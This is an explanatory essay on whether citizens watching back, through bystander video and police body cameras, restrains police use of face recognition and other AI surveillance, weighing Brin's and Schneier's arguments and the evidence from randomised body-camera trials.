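# Does reciprocal monitoring restrain AI-enabled policing and surveillance?

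## Police cameras, AI surveillance and the idea of watching back

Reciprocal monitoring is an arrangement in which people under observation can also observe, record or audit the people observing them. In policing, the familiar example is a bystander who films an arrest on a phone. A less visible example is an outsider who checks which searches officers have run in a police database. Supporters expect officers to show more restraint when they know others can examine their conduct. Police forces and immigration agencies now use artificial intelligence to identify faces, follow vehicles and search footage. These tools let officers see more of the public, but they don't necessarily make officers easier to observe.

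On 10 October 2025, for example, Border Patrol agents approached a group of teenagers outside East Aurora High School in Illinois. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026), a report for a Chicago television station, describes one agent asking another, "Can you do facials?", and the second pointing a phone at a teenager's face. The technology news site 404 Media describes what appears to be the same scan in more detail. One of the boys, who was filming on his own phone, said he was born in the United States. When he told the agents he had no ID, one of them got him to face the sun, held a phone over his face for a couple of seconds, read the screen and asked him to verify his name, at which point the video stops.

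That minute produced at least two records, the boy's video and a face scan. The video reached social media, where a state representative saw it and alerted the school. Illinois and Chicago now cite the incident in a lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The scan went to the government. DHS agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photographed face with federal databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The video shows nothing of the result except an agent asking for a name. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS keeps the scans for fifteen years.

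If an agent also wears a body camera, which records encounters with the public, there is a third record, and the agency holds it. ICE cameras in Oregon recorded agents using face recognition to identify farm workers they had just arrested. That footage became public through a class action, as Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains. In Chicago, a Border Patrol agent's body camera happened to capture the agent's own phone, on which colleagues were discussing a scan over WhatsApp. One message, in the CNN report reproduced in GoTranscript's *ICE Uses Phone Facial Recognition During Field Stops*, reads "results aren't good enough to be 100%". That message would have been useful to the person being scanned, who had no way to read it.

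### What counts as watching back

Reciprocal monitoring is weaker than symmetric transparency, the ideal that both sides can see equally much of each other. The writer David Brin calls that ideal reciprocal transparency. The engineer Steve Mann uses the word sousveillance for people with less power recording those with more. The Aurora boy practised sousveillance, so there was some reciprocal monitoring, but it was far from symmetric because he could not point his phone at an agent and get back a name and a file.

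Courts and inspectors also check the police, but they are third parties with legal powers, and the person under surveillance depends on them to look. In London, live face recognition cameras mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a police watchlist, and officers stopped Thompson, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy on using the cameras and lost in the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson got a hearing and a reasoned judgment, but no continuing means of checking what the cameras do. Watching back and legal oversight can still help each other, since a bystander's video can start a lawsuit, as in Illinois, and a lawsuit can force an agency to release its footage,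 as in Oregon.

In January 2026 DHS released an inventory of its AI systems. The inventory, as quoted by The Journalist's Resource, describes Mobile Fortify as able to capture faces, contactless fingerprints and photographs of identity documents. Anyone can now learn from it that the app exists and roughly what it does, but not whom an agent scanned on a given day or why, which a person would need to know to check the agent's conduct.

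Body cameras don't fit neatly into this scheme because they point away from the officer and towards the public, and the police usually own and store the footage. They still record the officer's voice, hands and decisions, so they can serve as a check on the officer, but only if the people recorded, or someone acting for them, can obtain the footage.

### How a body camera works

Officers usually wear the camera on the chest and turn it on at the start of a shift. Most models then film continuously but keep only the most recent footage, commonly about thirty seconds, in a buffer. When the officer presses the record button, the camera saves the buffered footage and keeps recording until the officer stops it, so the file starts a little before the press. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of American police and sheriffs' departments,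 found that 85.3% of agencies with cameras had a buffer feature.

A department's activation policy sets when an officer must turn the camera on and when it may be off. Most agencies require recording during traffic stops, arrests and searches, according to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*. Some departments also expect the camera to run through every call for service, while others leave that to the officer. Some systems can start recording automatically when an officer switches on the patrol car's lights or uses a Taser. Only eight agencies in the survey by Henry and colleagues reported cameras with automatic triggers, so in nearly every department an officer still has to decide to start recording.

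After a shift, the officer typically puts the camera in a dock, which copies the files to storage. Officers in 86.7% of the surveyed agencies must tag each video by type of incident, and the tag helps determine how long the department keeps it. A little over 72% of agencies store footage on an outside company's cloud service. Most of the rest run their own storage, which in a small department may be just an external hard drive.

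Police agencies vary in how long they keep video. Henry and colleagues asked agencies how long they would keep footage of the same routine traffic stop, which ended in a written warning. About 58% would keep it for between a month and a year, and 31% for more than a year and up to five. About 3% would delete it within a month, and a similar share would keep it indefinitely. A driver who decides to complain in the sixth week after a stop may therefore find that the video still exists in one town but not in the next. When someone requests footage, staff have to redact it first. For a thirty-minute stop with two cameras, 41% of agencies estimated that this would take one to two hours, and another 24% estimated three to four.

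### How widely police use them

Body-worn cameras spread through American policing in little more than a decade. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 47% of the country's 15,328 general-purpose state and local agencies had acquired them by 2016 (*Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016*, 2018). By 2020, its figures were about 62% for local police departments and 65% for sheriffs' offices, the latter up from 39% in 2016 (Brooks, *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020*, 2023).

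The newest national figure comes from a survey by Henry and colleagues, which the US Justice Department funded. In 2025, 640 of the 699 agencies that responded (91.6%) had body cameras. The national share is probably lower, because only 28% of the agencies that received the questionnaire responded, and those without cameras had less reason to do so. Large departments were also over-represented, but weighting the results by the true mix of agency sizes lowers the figure only to about 90%. Of the 59 agencies without cameras, 46 named the purchase cost as an obstacle and five saw no clear benefit.

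Federal immigration officers are a late and partial example of police wearing body cameras. ICE announced in 2026 that it would equip all its officers with them, but Stanley (2026) points out in *ICE Agents to Wear Body Cameras But the Fix is In*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the policy leaves the agency broad control over which videos the public sees. The policy requires only one member of each field team to wear a camera, according to the Washington Examiner's *ICE policy under Trump prohibits automatic release of body camera footage*.

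### The AI tools police use

A face recognition search compares one face image with a database to produce possible identities. The software converts the image into a string of numbers, compares it with the string for each stored face, and returns the closest matches that pass a threshold. A detective may search with a still from a security camera, and an agent may search from a phone in the street. Live systems such as London's check everyone who walks past against a watchlist.

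The match threshold and the size of the database together determine how often a search returns the wrong person. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Against a watchlist of 1,000 faces, a passer-by who is not on the list has about a one in a thousand chance of a false match. Against 1.2 billion images, the same software would return about 1,200 wrong candidates for a single face. Operators of large databases therefore have to set a much higher threshold, which makes the software miss more true matches. DHS told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS News, that Mobile Fortify has "a deliberately high-matching threshold" and uses only some immigration data. Errors are still possible. An Uber driver named Abdullahi, who was filmed being scanned by an officer, told Mother Jones (2026) that the app had brought up the profile of someone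 called "Ali".

Many departments treat a face recognition match only as a lead for further investigation. The police in Florence, Kentucky, have such a policy, according to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, ruling that police may not arrest someone solely on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

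Plate readers are camera systems that log the number plate, time and place of passing vehicles and make these records searchable. AI reads the plates, but the system's power comes from the accumulated log, which lets an officer enter a plate and see where that car has been without following it. Many of these systems also keep an audit log that records who searched, when, for what and the reason they gave. Officers can misuse plate readers, and Koebler (2026), in *'I Saw a Shiny Thing'*, drew on body camera footage for a story about an officer who used one to stalk a woman.

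Video analytics is software that picks out people, vehicles or events in camera footage and can follow them from one camera to the next. Trenton, New Jersey, has a growing network of such cameras that tracks pedestrians and motorists, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Departments can also use AI review, which transcribes or analyses their own footage to score officers or to select recordings for a human to check. AI review remains rare, and 20 agencies in the survey by Henry and colleagues, about 3%, had adopted it.

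Automated report writing uses the same body camera footage. Software transcribes the audio, a language model drafts the incident report from the transcript, and the officer corrects and signs it. Transcription errors can end up in the official report, and the main safeguard against them is the officer who was there.

### Why randomised trials matter here

Report-writing software also shows why a study's method matters. Departments that adopted it early report large time savings. *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (National Policing Institute, 2026) describes two studies that assigned the software at random and found no such savings, although the officers in them liked it and believed it had made them faster.

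In a randomised trial of body cameras, a computer usually picks at random which officers or shifts will have one. With enough officers, the groups with and without cameras are alike on average in everything else, including temperament, neighbourhood and things nobody measured. If the group with cameras then uses less force, the cause is either the cameras or luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck alone would plausibly produce.

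A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of cameras from other changes, because departments do not buy cameras at random times. Adoption jumped in 2015–16 and again in 2020–22, after the deaths of Michael Brown and George Floyd had led to protest and public scrutiny, either of which could change officers' behavior even without cameras. Early adopters may also differ from late ones. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, suggest this as one possible reason why the first studies of body cameras were promising but later results were mixed. Their review of reforms aimed at police force and complaints found few rigorous evaluations of anything except body cameras, the subject of ten of its eighteen studies.

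Random assignment does not solve every problem in these trials. An officer without a camera may behave differently when answering a call with a colleague who has one, because the camera records them both. This effect, called spillover, shrinks the measured gap between officers with and without cameras, so a trial can find little difference even where cameras changed everyone's conduct. Use of force, meaning an officer's use of physical force or a weapon, is also hard to measure because the data usually come from the department's own reports. If officers with cameras become more careful about reporting force, the count can rise while the amount of force stays the same.

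## The argument that equal visibility restrains power

### Brin's two cities

David Brin made the best-known case for watching back in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two imaginary cities of the near future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the second, anyone can use a wristwatch to see the view from any camera, including those inside police headquarters that show bookings and the camera control room. Brin imagines an officer there who arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that any number of strangers may be watching.

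Brin offers no third city without cameras because he expects cameras to spread whatever legislators do. He argues that as cameras shrink, laws against them mostly drive them out of sight, and that the rich and the police will always have the best ones. On his view, people can decide only who may look. If laws can in fact prevent some surveillance, people have more than two cities to choose from, and the second could be better than the first without being the best choice. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, thinks laws can do this. In *Don't Surrender the Privacy Battle* (2012) he suggests, for example, forbidding phone companies to keep records of anyone's contacts unless a court has put that person under surveillance.

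Brin uses a restaurant to illustrate how mutual visibility works. Diners rarely stare at each other, partly out of manners and partly because the person they stare at might look up and catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy diner could poke a hole in one and stare with little risk of being caught, so openness protects the diners' privacy better than the screens would.

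The chapter has less evidence for this than its tone suggests. Its figures come from British towns such as King's Lynn, where Brin reports that crime near sixty new cameras fell to a seventieth of its former level. Those cameras reported to the police, as in Brin's first city, so the figures don't show that visibility restrains the powerful. For that claim Brin relies on history, arguing that science, markets and democracies correct their errors because outsiders can criticise them.

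### Mann's sousveillance

Steve Mann came to a similar idea by building wearable cameras and walking into shops with them. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) coined the word from the French for "below" and "to watch". They wanted more equality between watchers and watched, and doubted that regulation would achieve this because other people would still control the information. Their best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. It led to a state trial in which the jury convicted none of the officers, though a federal jury later convicted two.

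The paper reports five street performances from 2001 in a large Canadian city. In one, the wearer had a head-mounted camera that flashed every nineteen seconds and a projector that showed the pictures on the floor. Shop staff often objected, especially in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. They usually relented when the wearer claimed to have no control over the camera, or complained into a headset to an imaginary boss that people did not want their pictures taken. Managers sometimes posed as sales clerks and told the wearer to get the manager's permission. When the performers asked about the dark domes on the ceiling, one shopkeeper called them light fixtures.

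These performances had no comparison groups, and the people who staged them also interpreted them. They still show a reaction missing from Brin's second city, where the arresting officer behaves better when watched. The shop staff in Mann's performances tried to get rid of the camera and tolerated it only when it seemed to belong to another organisation, which suggests that they minded the challenge to their authority more than being recorded. Mann and colleagues also end with a doubt about their own idea, writing that if everyone records everyone, the result may "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure."

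### The argument in five premises

Brin and Mann argue by scenario and performance, and neither lays the reasoning out in steps. For reciprocal monitoring to restrain the police, or anyone else who watches the public, five things have to be true:

1. Someone or something records what the watchers do.
2. People outside the watchers' control can obtain the record.
3. Someone examines it.
4. Misconduct that comes to light has consequences for the person responsible.
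5. The recording does not give the watchers more power over the watched than it takes away.

The first four are the steps that lead from an officer's act to a consequence for the officer, and all four are needed. The fifth applies to the whole arrangement. Cameras could expose every abusive officer in a city and still not meet the fifth condition if the police also used the pictures to track everyone who attended a protest.

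Brin's second city meets the first two premises because every feed is open, and its inhabitants' curiosity supplies the third. The fourth depends on courts and officials who will act on what the public sees. One reply in the discussion under a later post of Brin's concedes that sousveillance works only in a society that is "already largely free". Brin treats the fifth as something the city must accept to have the other four. He admits that the city would have to decide whether convicted criminals may use the cameras, and whether anyone may use software to pick one face out of a crowd.

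The security technologist Bruce Schneier, Brin's chief critic, describes a real case in which a recording did hold police to account. Police arrested Erik Crespo, aged seventeen, over a shooting in a New York lift in 2005. A detective questioned him and later denied under oath having done so, but Crespo had secretly recorded the session on an MP3 player. He kept the recording himself, his lawyers examined it, and prosecutors then offered him seven years instead of the fifteen they had offered earlier. The detective faced perjury charges. The recording gave the police no new power over Crespo, because a security camera had already captured his part in the shooting. It also helped that the recording directly contradicted a sworn statement, since disputes over whether an officer pushed someone too hard are rarely so clear.

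### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Schneier tells Crespo's story in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), an essay against Brin. He argues that mutual disclosure keeps a balance of power only where one already exists. He gives the example of a police officer who stops you and demands identification. With your name, the officer can search police databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can't do anything comparable with it.

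Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He doesn't write out an equation, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose the value of information is its amount raised to the exponent of the person who has it, and a citizen's exponent is 1 while an officer's is 3. If each learns two units about the other, the information is worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the officer. If each learns four units, it is worth 4 and 64, so the gap grows from 6 to 60 even though both learned the same amount. If their exponents were equal, there would be no gap at any level of equal disclosure.

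Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He accepts that power multiplies the value of information but says that it multiplies the value of secrets too, so a secretive society suits the powerful even better than a transparent one. He argues that ordinary people can increase their power by pooling it, through campaign groups and the loosely organised crowds that the internet makes possible. He also says that when officers arrest people for filming them, judges throw the arrests out "Every time", but he gives no count to support this large claim. He does not address the example of the officer and the identity card.

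The same invented numbers show why Brin and Schneier can each feel that the other has missed the point. If the officer will learn four units about the citizen whatever happens, the officer has 64 under one-way surveillance and the citizen has nothing. Under mutual disclosure the officer still has 64, and the citizen has 4. The citizen has gained, as Brin argues, but the two are still far from equal, as Schneier argues. Schneier wants a third arrangement, in which the government becomes more transparent but the public does not. He supports open-records laws and cameras trained on police, and opposes surveillance of everyone without a warrant. If the law limited the officer to two units while the citizen kept four, the officer would have 8 and the citizen 4.

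Brin doubts that Schneier's arrangement is achievable. Somebody has to decide who is powerful enough to lose their privacy, he says, and the powerful will make that decision. He asks for one historical example of an elite that let others take away its ability to watch. The disagreement is therefore a practical one about whether law can limit what the state collects. If it can, Schneier's arrangement is better than Brin's by Brin's own standards. If it can't, mutual disclosure is still better than one-sided surveillance, though Schneier's objection shows that the improvement is small.

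### Two people who know each other's names

Schneier's objection holds when a driver and an officer learn each other's names at a traffic stop, because the officer gains much more from this equal exchange. The officer can run the driver's name through a database at the roadside and act on the result within minutes, without asking anyone's permission. The driver can file a complaint, look for earlier lawsuits against the officer or contact a reporter, but each of these depends on a supervisor, a judge or an editor who may do nothing.

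Pooling information, as Brin suggests, helps the driver somewhat. One driver can do little with the officer's name, but a civil-liberties group that collects forty complaints naming the same officer has found a pattern that no single driver could see. The group's strength comes from examining the records and pressing for consequences, the third and fourth premises, and not from the symmetry of the original exchange. Pooling also works months later, too late to stop the officer from running the search.

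Readers of Schneier's blog, where he reposted the essay as *Privacy and Power*, found a better answer to the traffic stop than Brin had. One, posting as Karellen, said that in a properly transparent society the driver could see not only the officer's name but also every search the officer had made, and could read any record the officer had created and challenge its errors. This would tell the driver how the officer uses power, which is what the driver needs to know. An essay on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, similarly recommends that people worry less about keeping their data from organisations and more about finding out what organisations do with it.

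Other readers attacked Karellen's proposal. One wrote that an officer could keep a private list on paper, and that anyone who trusts a government to open its files might as well trust it to respect privacy. Karellen answered that paper lists have always existed and don't scale. The objection about trust is harder to answer. Still, an outsider can sometimes test a promise to publish searches, for example by arranging a known search and checking whether it appears, but has no similar way to test a promise not to look at someone's file.

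Brin's restaurant is a good description of two equals who know each other's names, such as neighbours. Either can look the other up, gossip or complain to the council, and neither can open a police file. Schneier's objection doesn't apply to them because anything one does, the other can do back. Stallman worked in similar conditions at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab from 1971 to 1981, where the shared computer had no security and anyone could watch what anyone else was doing. He says people treated each other decently. He was the open system's most faithful defender, and later concluded that it worked because nobody there had much power over anyone else.

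Mutual visibility can fail to protect people even between equals, because exposure may harm one far more than the other. *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* objects that reciprocity works only when everyone's eccentricities matter about equally, which is rarely so in the cases that most worry privacy advocates. One of Schneier's readers gives the example of a gay person living among people who disapprove. If that person and a neighbour learn everything about each other, the neighbour has learned something dangerous, while the gay person may have learned only what the neighbour likes to watch on television. Stallman gives a similar example from work. A boss who sees an employee at a baseball game and disapproves can sack the employee, but an employee who sees the boss in a bar has nobody to report it to unless the boss's own boss objects to bars.

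Brin (2015) later made a more modest claim in *What elites DO to us is more important than what they know*. He denies ever having said that citizens could match elites. He argues that citizens only need to see well enough to deter elites, and that what the powerful do matters much more than what they know. His example is Najee Rivera, whom two Philadelphia officers were accused of beating without provocation. Rivera's girlfriend visited local businesses until she found security footage, which cleared him of assault and led to the officers' arrest. The officers had not yet been tried when Brin wrote.

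This claim concerns reciprocal monitoring and no longer depends on symmetric transparency. It applies well to a beating in the street, which any nearby camera can record, but much less well to a watch list, because an official adds a name on a screen and the person may never learn of it. Stallman makes the same point about high officials, whose worst acts take place in meetings and private messages that street cameras cannot capture. Brin wants sousveillance to cover automated identification too, and his website's transparency page calls sousveillance essential if face recognition is not to lead to Big Brother. For that, people would need access to records of official searches, which bystanders cannot produce with their phones.

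### Why being watched might change what officers do

Premises one to four describe how misconduct could come to have consequences for an officer. Researchers who study body cameras have a second explanation, which does not require anyone to face consequences. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) drew on both explanations in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, when they introduced the first randomised trial of the cameras, in Rialto, California.

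One explanation is self-awareness. People who know they are being watched become more conscious of their conduct, compare it with what others expect and adjust it. *The Effect of Body Worn Cameras on Police Use of Force* (2015), another report on the Rialto trial, treats this as the general mechanism by which cameras work and notes that most species change their behaviour when they sense an observer. The other explanation is deterrence. People avoid misconduct when they think they are likely to be caught and face consequences, and a recording raises that likelihood.

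It matters whether cameras restrain officers mainly through self-awareness or through deterrence. If self-awareness accounts for most of the effect, the first premise is almost enough. A visible camera would improve conduct even if nobody ever watched the footage, and arguments about public access and review would be secondary. If the effect comes mostly from deterrence, officers will realize that a camera without review or punishment is no threat to them. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, the prison design that Mann and colleagues set out to invert, falls between the two. The inmates behave because they can never tell whether a guard is looking, but that uncertainty frightens them only because the guard can punish them.

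For self-awareness to restrain officers, they must also have the right audience in mind. Ariel and colleagues cite research on police culture in which officers sorted misconduct into grades, including "wrong but everybody does it". A camera might remind an officer of what the public expects or of what colleagues do, and these may differ. The camera also faces the public, so it makes them self-aware too. If force falls after a department buys cameras, part of the fall may come from calmer suspects, and that part would be weak evidence that cameras restrain the police.

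Experiments can help separate the two explanations. If self-awareness drives the effect, making a camera more noticeable should strengthen it. Researchers in Miami Beach tested this, using data from 2017, by putting a conspicuous "VIDEO & AUDIO" sticker on some officers' cameras, chosen at random. Lexipol's *Body-Worn Cameras and the 'Civilizing Effect'*, a summary from a company that sells policies and training to police departments, reports that the sticker did not reduce force. That counts against the idea that more awareness brings more restraint. It is weaker evidence against self-awareness itself, because the comparison officers also wore cameras, and the people they met may already have noticed them.

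*Paradoxical Effects of Self-Awareness of Being Observed* (2018), a multi-site trial by Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, also casts doubt on the self-awareness explanation. It examined assaults on officers, which should fall if people behave better on camera, and reported effects described in its title as paradoxical.

*The deterrence spectrum* (2018), by the same researchers, uses deterrence to explain why cameras seem to work in some places and backfire in others. It argues that the more discretion officers have over the camera, the less it deters them and the more force they use. At the far end of the spectrum it describes over-deterrence, in which officers become so wary that they withdraw from encounters.

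### The chance of a sanction

Deterrence has a simple arithmetic. Before misconduct can cost an officer anything, a camera has to record it, someone has to review the recording, the reviewer has to judge it misconduct, and the department or a court has to punish it. Each step happens only some of the time, so the chance of getting through all four is a product:

chance of sanction = recorded × reviewed × judged misconduct × punished

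Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, "punished" is the share of acts judged to be misconduct that lead to a penalty. The first factor corresponds to the first premise. The second combines premises two and three, because nobody can review a recording they cannot get. The last two correspond to the fourth premise.

The figures in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real department. The last column gives the chance that an officer who commits a hundred such acts is sanctioned at least once, assuming for simplicity that the acts are independent.

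| Illustrative case | Recorded | Reviewed | Judged misconduct | Punished | Chance per act | Chance over 100 acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 8% |
| Cameras record everything | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Reviewers see every recording | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | over 99% |
| Full review, rare punishment | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 55% |

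At the starting point, an officer faces a sanction for about 0.08% of acts. Better cameras barely change this because existing ones already record four acts in five. Full review raises the chance a hundredfold, to 8%. If the department then punishes one finding in fifty instead of one in five, the chance falls to 0.8%, which removes about nine-tenths of the gain from full review.

The chance of a sanction is the product of the probabilities of recording, review, judgement and punishment, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. With 1% review, it cannot exceed 0.01 even if the cameras miss nothing and every reviewed act ends in dismissal. If reviewers saw everything, the punishment rate would become the new limit. Money spent on factors other than the smallest is mostly wasted. In the starting case, perfect recording would multiply the result by at most 1.25, perfect judgement by 2, certain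 punishment by 5 and full review by 100. The argument therefore depends more on actual review and punishment rates than on the number of cameras on the street.

The real factors also depend on the kind of act. Departments don't choose recordings to review entirely at random, and a complaint usually leads someone to check the footage. If departments review half the acts that provoke a complaint, the chance of a sanction for those acts is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, fifty times the starting figure, even if the overall review rate stays near 1%. The chance remains lowest for abuse of people who are too frightened to complain. Officers can also lower the chance through their discretion over recording. If an officer usually leaves the camera off before misbehaving, the "recorded" factor might fall to 0.1 for that misconduct, and the chance of a sanction would then be only 0.01 even if the department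 reviewed every recording.

Officers respond to the chance of a sanction as they perceive it, which may be far from the true chance. A newly issued camera might feel riskier than it is until months pass and nobody mentions the footage. Officers also respond to the risk of being punished for proper conduct. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1% of proper encounters to be misconduct. With full review and the other starting figures, the chance of an undeserved sanction is 0.8 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0016 per encounter, or between one and two a year for an officer with a thousand encounters. With 1% review, it would be about one in sixty years. Full review would therefore give officers a reason to avoid people altogether, which is the withdrawal that *The deterrence spectrum* describes.

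The fifth premise is not part of the product. Officers in two departments could face the same 0.08 chance of sanction even if one department opened its recordings only after a complaint and the other searched them every night for the faces of people it wanted to find. Officers in both would have the same reason to behave well on camera, but residents of the second city would give up much more privacy.

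## What the body-camera trials found on force and complaints

### The Rialto trial

The first randomised trial of body cameras ran for a year from February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. All 54 of its frontline officers took part. Each week a computer program randomly assigned the coming shifts, for a total of 489 with cameras and 499 without. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, with a few exceptions such as conversations with informants, and had to tell people they were recording. The department counted force only when it went beyond a basic hold, such as the use of pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a police dog or a gun.

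The department recorded 17 uses of force on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them, and Ariel and colleagues concluded that force was about twice as likely without cameras. With only 25 incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine even if cameras made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about a tenth more force with cameras to almost five times as much without them.

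Complaints in Rialto fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. Two of those three came from camera shifts, so the fall appears only in the year-on-year comparison, and the randomised comparison gives no evidence that cameras caused it. Force also fell on the shifts without cameras, where the department recorded about half of the roughly 34 incidents expected at the previous year's rate. Either the cameras changed how officers behaved even when they were not wearing them, or the fall had another cause.

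### Ten trials and a rise in assaults

Ariel and a larger group of researchers repeated the Rialto design elsewhere and combined ten trials from eight police forces in the United States and the United Kingdom, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) reports that on average the cameras had no effect on police use of force. The difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Assaults on officers per thousand arrests were 14% higher on camera shifts, a statistically significant difference.

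The average combines opposing results. Force was about 55% lower on camera shifts in three of the trials but higher at most of the other sites, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes. The researchers wrote that this result "flip[s] the theoretical basis for the study on its head", because officers had no obvious reason to use more force when a camera was certain to record it. They later attributed much of the difference between sites to how much choice officers had over when to record.

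The assaults are also hard to explain. The group suggests that a camera can make officers so self-conscious that they lose control of a confrontation. Another possibility is that cameras lead officers to report more of the assaults on themselves, since an officer may be readier to write up a shove that is on video. The ten trials cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Complaints fell on both kinds of shift

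The same group counted complaints against 1,847 officers at seven sites, including Rialto. In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) report that complaints from the public fell 93%, from 1,539 in the year before the trials to 113 a year during them. But officers drew almost as many complaints on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them. Summed across the sites, there were 27 complaints on camera shifts and 30 on the others.

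The researchers attribute this to spillover. The same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, so those who learned to be careful on camera may have stayed careful when not recorded. The researchers call this contagious accountability, and think it also reached colleagues outside the trial. They use it to argue that the cameras worked mainly on officers, because people whom officers stopped on camera-free shifts had no camera to calm them.

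That argument holds if the cameras caused the fall, but the study had no comparison department without cameras. The researchers concede that forces might have changed how they handled complaints at about the same time, though they think it implausible that all of them did so just as the trials began. They also point out that complaints had been rising in most British forces, so a general decline is an unlikely explanation.

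Two sites, with 111 and 105 frontline officers, each recorded exactly 331 complaints in the year before the trial. That is about three per officer, while no other site had much more than one. The identical totals may be a coincidence, or the earlier count may include officers who were never in the trial. Without those two sites the fall in complaints is still 90%, but that figure would also be exaggerated if earlier counts at other sites included officers outside the trial.

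### What spillover does to a trial

Randomising officers instead of shifts removes the problem of habit, because officers in the comparison group never wear a camera. But officers answer calls together, so a colleague's camera may still record officers in the comparison group.

Washington, DC, ran one of the largest trials of this kind. According to the city's own account, The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, a lottery decided which of more than 2,200 officers would wear a camera, and the researchers published their analysis plan before looking at the data. They found no statistically significant effect on any outcome. Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force a year per thousand officers, but the true figure could lie anywhere between 97 fewer and 244 more. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*, an economic review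 of the research by Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021), gives the same result as a 9% rise, with an interval from a 12% fall to a 30% rise.

They also note that officers from both groups turned up at nearly a third of the calls. Suppose that a camera cuts force by 20% whenever one is present, and that the remaining calls divide evenly between the two groups. Comparison officers would then have a colleague's camera present at half their calls, so their use of force would fall by 10%. For every 100 incidents expected without cameras, the trial would record 80 in the camera group and 90 in the comparison group, a difference of 11% instead of 20%. Back-up is probably more common at violent calls, which would shrink the measured effect further.

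Spillover of this kind can shrink the estimate of a real benefit towards zero but cannot reverse its sign, so it doesn't explain why Washington's estimate showed a rise in force. The rise could be due to chance, since zero lies well inside the interval, or to officers with cameras reporting force more carefully.

A trial in Boston was designed to measure spillover. Researchers randomly chose one police district from each of five matched pairs, then randomly chose which officers in those districts would wear cameras. Officers without cameras in the camera districts drew 38.3% fewer complaints than officers in districts with no cameras. A trial inside a single district would have missed this reduction. Williams and colleagues conclude that spillover may have hidden an effect in trials that found none, and probably led other trials to underestimate the benefits they found.

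### New York and Las Vegas

The New York trial avoided most spillover by randomising whole precincts. The researchers took the 40 precincts with the most complaints, matched them in pairs, and gave cameras to one precinct in each pair. The trial included 3,889 officers and was the largest camera trial when Williams and colleagues reviewed it. Complaints fell by 21.1%, and use of force rose by a statistically insignificant 1.9%.

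New York's trial is a useful check on contagious accountability because its comparison officers worked in other precincts and did not alternate between days with and without cameras. That should have removed most of any spillover and shown the cameras' full effect, which was a 21% fall in complaints. Some influence may have leaked between precincts, but not enough to plausibly explain the difference from the 93% fall at the seven sites. Something other than cameras probably contributed to the falls there. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that London's trial, which gave cameras to teams, found a 33% fall in allegations per officer, closer to New York's result than to Rialto's.

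Even the New York trial estimated the effect on force imprecisely, with an interval from a 26% fall to a 40% rise. Officers use force too seldom for most trials to detect modest changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, a trial needs about 1,500 uses of force in the group without cameras. Officers without cameras in Washington used non-fatal force an average of 0.81 times a year each. At that rate, a trial would need about 1,850 officers in each group for a full year, even with no spillover between groups. Randomising by precinct raises the number further, because officers in the same precinct tend to be similar.

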